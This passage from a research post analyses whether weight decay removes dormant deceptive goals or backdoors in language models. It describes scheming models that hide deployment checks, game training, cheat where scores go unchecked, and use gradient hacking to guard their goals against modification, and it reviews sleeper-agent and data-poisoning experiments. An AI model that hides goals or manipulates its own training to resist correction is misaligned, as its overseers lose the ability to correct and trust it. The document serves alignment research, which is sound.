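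The post's penalty depends on whether a gate is active, but weight decay shrinks any weight the loss isn't sensitive to, even in a circuit that runs on every input. Such a circuit could check for deployment and always return "still in training". If a ReLU turns that result into a zero, small changes to the circuit's weights don't affect the loss, so those weights get no gradient and weight decay shrinks them.

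This makes decay harder to evade than the penalty. Another commenter described a network with two mirrored halves, in which each neuron has a partner that fires exactly when it doesn't. The network picks a half at random for each input and discards the other half's output, so every neuron fires half the time and the penalty detects nothing unusual. But a hidden check in this network would have no effect on the training loss, so decay would still shrink it.

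The main objection to "use it or lose it" was that a network could avoid decay by using every weight for something useful. In particular, the input could determine where in the network the deployment check took place, so that no fixed set of weights would be used only for the check.

The participant who had suggested decay replied that this doesn't solve the problem, because the weights that choose the location would decay too. It was also unclear why training would build many scattered copies of a check when the extra weights would increase the weight decay penalty. If the model deliberately steered its own training to produce them, it would have to be so capable that it could probably find an easier way to achieve its goal.

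The answer was an example in which the check's location varies as a side effect of other computation. Suppose the network learns to act as an interpreter, made of repeated units that each carry out one line of an internal program. Programs contain loops that run longer on some inputs than on others, so the line that checks for deployment runs on different units for different inputs. The network needs these loops anyway, so no extra weights are required to choose the location.

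The interpreter in this example survives weight decay because its units do useful work on every input. But the network also has to store the program that the interpreter runs. If some weights store only the line that checks for deployment, the loss doesn't depend on them, so they decay no matter where in the network the interpreter runs that line.

Those instructions could be very small, however. A language model has to represent deception, ambition and long-term planning to predict what people write, so gradients maintain the weights that represent them. The dormant part might only be a connection that applies this knowledge to the model's own behavior. Having few weights doesn't slow the connection's decay, but if it consists of a few biases, it would escape decay under most training recipes. If its trigger overlaps with ordinary inputs, active tasks can also hold part of it in place, as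 in the earlier examples of shared weights.

Harmful behavior may also arise without any dormant machinery. Another commenter imagined a model that learns addition from a few sums of single digits, always with the smaller number first, and later gets 10 + 2. The problem is of a new kind, but the model may solve it with the same algorithm it used throughout training. Similarly, a model that has learned to do whatever raises its score might behave well where its developers check the score carefully and cheat where they don't. Its weights are in constant use, so the decay argument doesn't apply.

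The defender of weight decay agreed that a deceptive circuit that helps with the task would be worse than an idle one if training couldn't find a harmless alternative nearby. They were hopeful that it could, because separate training runs seem to find good solutions in one connected region of low loss, and averaging the weights of two good large models usually gives another good model.

A connected region lets the weights reach a harmless alternative but doesn't move them toward it. Boursier and colleagues' results suggest that weak decay moves weights within such a region toward smaller norms, so decay would favor the harmless circuit only if that circuit did the task with a smaller norm. The harmless circuit might well do so, since it has one fewer function, but the bad goal could also be part of a compact way of doing the task.

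### When the goal shapes behavior during training

A goal that a model acts on during training isn't dormant. A scheming model behaves well in training because it expects this to help it pursue some other goal later, which the literature calls training-gaming. That goal is one of the causes of the good behavior, and training reinforces whatever causes good behavior. But many goals would lead to the same behavior. A model that wants to make paperclips after deployment would act the same in training as one that wants to make staples, so the loss doesn't depend on which of these goals the model has.

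In early 2023, Alex Lawsen argued in a forum thread that weight decay would change a deceptive model's goal, because decay should simplify anything that can be simplified without raising the training loss. Lawsen based this intuition mainly on the cleanup phase that Nanda and colleagues found in grokking. On this view, a deceptive model should expect its goal to drift toward one that is simpler to represent.

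The same argument applies to good goals. A model that started out sharing its developers' aims would drift toward a simple substitute for those aims, unless it noticed the drift in time and helped the developers freeze the relevant weights, which Lawsen thought would be extremely hard.

Lawsen also suggested that if fooling overseers is easier than preventing drift, a deceptive model that waits for a chance to act may no longer have the same goal when the chance comes. It might do better to reveal itself, bargain with its developers and help with its own oversight. Lawsen later added that a model able to write to unmonitored external memory could limit the drift without any control over its weights.

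Weight decay penalizes the size of weights, not complexity as such, so the argument requires simpler goals to need less weight. A small example shows what would happen if they did. Let p be the weight behind a paperclip goal and s the weight behind a staple goal, and suppose that the model behaves well as long as p + 2s = 1. A unit of weight behind staples motivates the model twice as much, perhaps because the network already represents staples more strongly. The model starts with p = 1 and s = 0. The gradients of plain gradient descent hold the total at 1, and decay shrinks whatever the total doesn't fix:

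| S | p | s | Motivation from paperclips | Motivation from staples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 69% | 31% |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 49% | 51% |
| After long decay | 0.2 | 0.4 | 20% | 80% |

In this example, the staple goal comes to dominate because it needs smaller weights, but it doesn't fully replace the other goal. If each goal depended on a product of two weights, the solution with the smallest weights would contain only the staple goal. But the change might never start, because neither of the staple goal's weights gets a gradient when both are zero.

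The change takes as long as erasing an idle weight. Even at λ = 0.1, the large SFT run described earlier would add at most about 0.12 to S. Over the 400-step RL run, the share of motivation from paperclips would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. A model can't training-game until it can reason about its own training, so such a goal probably forms late, when little weight decay remains. Lawsen's mechanism looks sound in principle, but under current training recipes it would mostly act on goals that form early in pretraining.

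Others went further and argued that if the hidden goal matters only because it leads the model to seek reward, the simplest change might be to drop it and let the model value reward for its own sake. The pressure against representing the goal could be tiny and still add up over many updates, and reasoning about the goal on every episode uses computation that could go to the task. The main objection was that reward may not be simple to represent either. A goal built from concepts the model already needs might take hardly any additional weight, and pressure toward simplicity would not further change a goal already in its simplest form.

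### Carlsmith's goal-guarding hypothesis

In *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, a section of *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith asks whether scheming would preserve a model's goal. The usual story is that the model wants its goal to survive because agents who share it will promote it later, that training-gaming preserves the goal well enough, and that the surviving goal eventually gains enough power to make the effort worthwhile. The second claim is the goal-guarding hypothesis.

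Carlsmith uses the term "crystallization hypothesis" for the extreme view that a model's goals basically stop changing once it starts training-gaming. On this view, the model is already aiming at reward, so changing its goals could only make it do worse, and training improves only its skill. In a weaker version, goals still change somewhat, but less than they would have otherwise.

Carlsmith doubts that goals and skills separate so neatly. Suppose an altruist agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years for billions of dollars to give away. Throughout, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce whatever led to better stacking. The altruist seems more likely to end up loving well-stacked bricks than to stay altruistic by stacking as well as possible, which is what the crystallization hypothesis predicts. If the same weights support a model's goals and its skills, the gradients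 that improve the skills will also change the goals, with or without weight decay.

In the same section, Carlsmith also credits Katja Grace with the point that once many goals would motivate training-gaming equally well, the content of the goal is free to "float around". Regularization (a general term for penalties such as weight decay) is one thing that could move it. This is close to Lawsen's argument, but without a specified direction. Gradient noise could move the goal too.

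If a model knew that its goal would drift from paperclips to staples, it would have less reason to training-game. Carlsmith guesses that it wouldn't training-game at all, but allows that it might if the change were smaller. For example, a model that wants paperclips would still gain from empowering a successor that wants blue paperclips. The size of the changes depends partly on how hard training pushes for the last bit of reward. If it pushes hard and goals keep changing, Carlsmith expects them to change a lot, until they reach whatever form earns the most reward.

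So a goal could disappear or change in several ways, which the debate often treats as one:

| Process | Cause | Effect on the goal | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Decay, with no gradient against it | Its weights shrink until it no longer affects behavior | Proportional to ηλ |
| Simplification | Decay, while gradients preserve the behavior | Its content shifts toward whatever needs less weight | Proportional to ηλ |
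| Overwriting | Gradients from the current data | It changes along with tasks or skills that share its weights | Depends on η and the overlap, not on λ |

Overwriting is the only one of these forces that can do much to wear away a dormant goal during current fine-tuning and RL. Its effect is also the hardest to predict, because it depends on how the network stores the goal.

### Can a model hold its own weights in place?

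Lawsen's argument has an exception for gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately behaves so that training changes it in a particular way. In the standard example, from the post *Gradient hacking*, the model checks whether its goal still meets some condition and performs terribly if the goal doesn't. Any small change to the goal would then raise the loss, so gradient descent doesn't change the goal.

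A check that raises the loss when a dormant goal is altered would have to do more to protect the goal from decay than from gradients. Gradient descent avoids changes that raise the loss, but AdamW's decay shrinks the goal's weights regardless of the loss. If the check has a sharp threshold, small changes to the goal have no effect on the loss until its weights cross that threshold. Until then, neither the goal nor the check gets a gradient, and the weights of both shrink. If the threshold is a 5% reduction in the size of the goal's weights, decay reaches it in about 1,700 steps at η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1.

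*Gradient hacking* says that gradient descent will probably remove the check if the model really starts to fail, so the model must avoid reaching that point. Weight decay would eventually take it there anyway, which endangers the goal. In RL at η = 3 × 10⁻⁶, however, the same 5% decay takes about 170,000 steps, so a sharp check could outlast any ordinary run.

A gradual check would work better. If performance fell slightly with every slight change to the goal, the goal's weights would always receive a gradient to oppose decay. As calculated earlier, even a small gradient is enough if it consistently pushes the weights away from zero. However, the check would also cause a small permanent loss in performance, so training would tend to weaken it.

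Carlsmith likewise thinks the check would have to respond to tiny changes in the goal, and that the model would need access to its own goals and a way to commit itself to the policy. This seems hard for any model that isn't "wildly superhuman". *Gradient hacking* is less reassuring and suggests the method isn't very difficult once a model has thought of it. The arithmetic doesn't settle which is right, but it shows that very little force would cancel weight decay.

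### Behaviors that researchers trained in on purpose

No one has a confirmed example of a dormant goal to measure. The nearest substitute is a backdoor, a behavior that researchers or attackers train a model to show only when the input contains a certain trigger. Researchers can then train the model on clean data, which never contains the trigger, and measure how long the behavior lasts without use.

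The best-known experiment is by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who called their models "sleeper agents". According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, RL from human feedback and adversarial training, which seeks out bad behavior and trains against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests while keeping the behavior. The behaviors persisted most in larger models and in models that had reasoned in a hidden scratchpad.

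The survival of the backdoors in Hubinger and colleagues' experiment hardly tests "use it or lose it", though some people read it as evidence against the idea. At typical post-training settings, decay removes a fraction of a percent of an idle weight, so "use it or lose it" predicts that the backdoors would survive. The experiment is better evidence about overwriting, because the triggered behavior persisted in large models despite gradients from training that was meant to remove bad behavior.

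Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, come closer to a test because they continued pretraining itself. They used a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with a backdoor that makes it switch from English to German. They measured the attack success rate, the share of triggered responses that switch language. Once it was near 100%, they trained on clean data only.

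In one set of runs, they started from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining and continued for at least 1,700 steps on clean data. In another, they added the backdoor at step 142,000 and trained on clean data for the remaining 995 steps of the original schedule, at its lowest learning rate. The table estimates how much decay could have contributed, assuming η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1 for the halfway runs and a tenth of that learning rate for the late run. The values for the halfway runs are the peak settings used above for Olmo 3 7B, a model of about the same size.

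| Clean training | Estimated S | One idle matrix keeps | Six in a row keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 steps from halfway | 0.051 | 95% | 74% |
| 3,000 steps from halfway | 0.09 | 91% | 58% |
| 995 steps at the end | 0.003 | 99.7% | 98% |

The attack success rate fell slowly in all these runs. In the halfway runs, decay could explain a noticeable part of the fall if the backdoor passed through many matrices and was only just strong enough to change the language. Decay can't explain why backdoors trained in with different mixtures of data faded at different speeds. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Decay shrinks the weights of both by the same factor, so the difference must come from gradients or from how each circuit is built. Souly and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from these comparisons because they made only three.

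Decay explains almost none of the fall in the late run, where even six idle matrices in a row would keep 98% of their signal. Decay also doesn't match the shape of the curve. Souly and colleagues found that the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it dropped about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. At a constant learning rate, decay would shrink the weights about ten times as much in the second interval as in the first.

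Random wandering is also a poor explanation, although it moves each weight further than the backdoor training did. The late run had five batches of trigger examples. If their gradients were about as large as the usual noise, they moved a typical weight by about 5η, whereas 995 steps of noise move it by about 32η. But the five batches, unlike noise, push all of a neuron's weights in a coordinated direction. For a neuron with 4,096 inputs, the coordinated change alters the response to the trigger by about 5 × √4,096 = 320 units, while the noise alters it by about 32. The backdoor's signal would still be ten times as strong as the noise, whatever the learning rate.

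The remaining possible cause is gradients that work against the backdoor, even though the clean data never contain the trigger. One result supports this. Right after the backdoor was inserted, phrases that merely resembled the trigger sometimes switched the language too. This side effect disappeared quickly during clean training, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. Weight decay shrinks weights regardless of which phrases they respond to, but ordinary text probably overlaps more with the similar phrases than with the trigger, so its gradients would correct the side effect first.

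Backdoors from pretraining also vary in whether they survive post-training. Souly and colleagues report that theirs didn't survive the fine-tuning they tried. They also review a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which backdoors that produce gibberish seemed to persist through SFT and DPO, while those that unlock harmful answers mostly didn't. Weight decay is too weak at this stage to remove either kind, and it wouldn't distinguish between them. Safety training data would affect them differently because it is full of harmful requests and contains almost no gibberish, so its gradients push directly against only the harmful answers.

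Souly and colleagues caution that both of these studies used smaller models and supervised fine-tuning, whereas Hubinger and colleagues found persistence in larger models with RL. The studies differ in model size, training method and how the behavior entered the model, so it is unclear from these results which difference matters most.

A behavior can also last because the training data occasionally reinforce it. Souly and colleagues trained models of different sizes from scratch with the same 250 trigger documents spread at random through the data. Between trigger documents, the smallest model trained on about 50 million tokens of other text and the largest on about a billion, yet the behavior ended up about equally strong in both. At four million tokens per batch, a billion tokens is 260 steps. By the earlier estimate, a single gradient can offset decay for up to 500 steps in a weight that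 also receives noise. The decay argument assumes that a dormant goal's weights receive no gradient, so it wouldn't apply to a goal that stray text reinforced this often.

Work from 2026 offers only indirect evidence on persistence. In the OLMo 2 1B rerun described earlier, most of the effect of single exposures survived post-training, which is again consistent with weak decay and limited overwriting. Han and colleagues varied λ in pretraining but measured new learning, not the loss of old behaviors. A direct test would be to continue clean pretraining from one backdoored checkpoint at several values of λ, including zero.

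Even that test would use a fairly artificial behavior. A backdoor's trigger is usually a fixed word or phrase, which can be almost unrelated to the rest of the data. A goal that a model developed by itself would probably be activated by many situations and depend on the model's general understanding of them. It would share more weights with active tasks, which would protect it from decay but expose it to overwriting.
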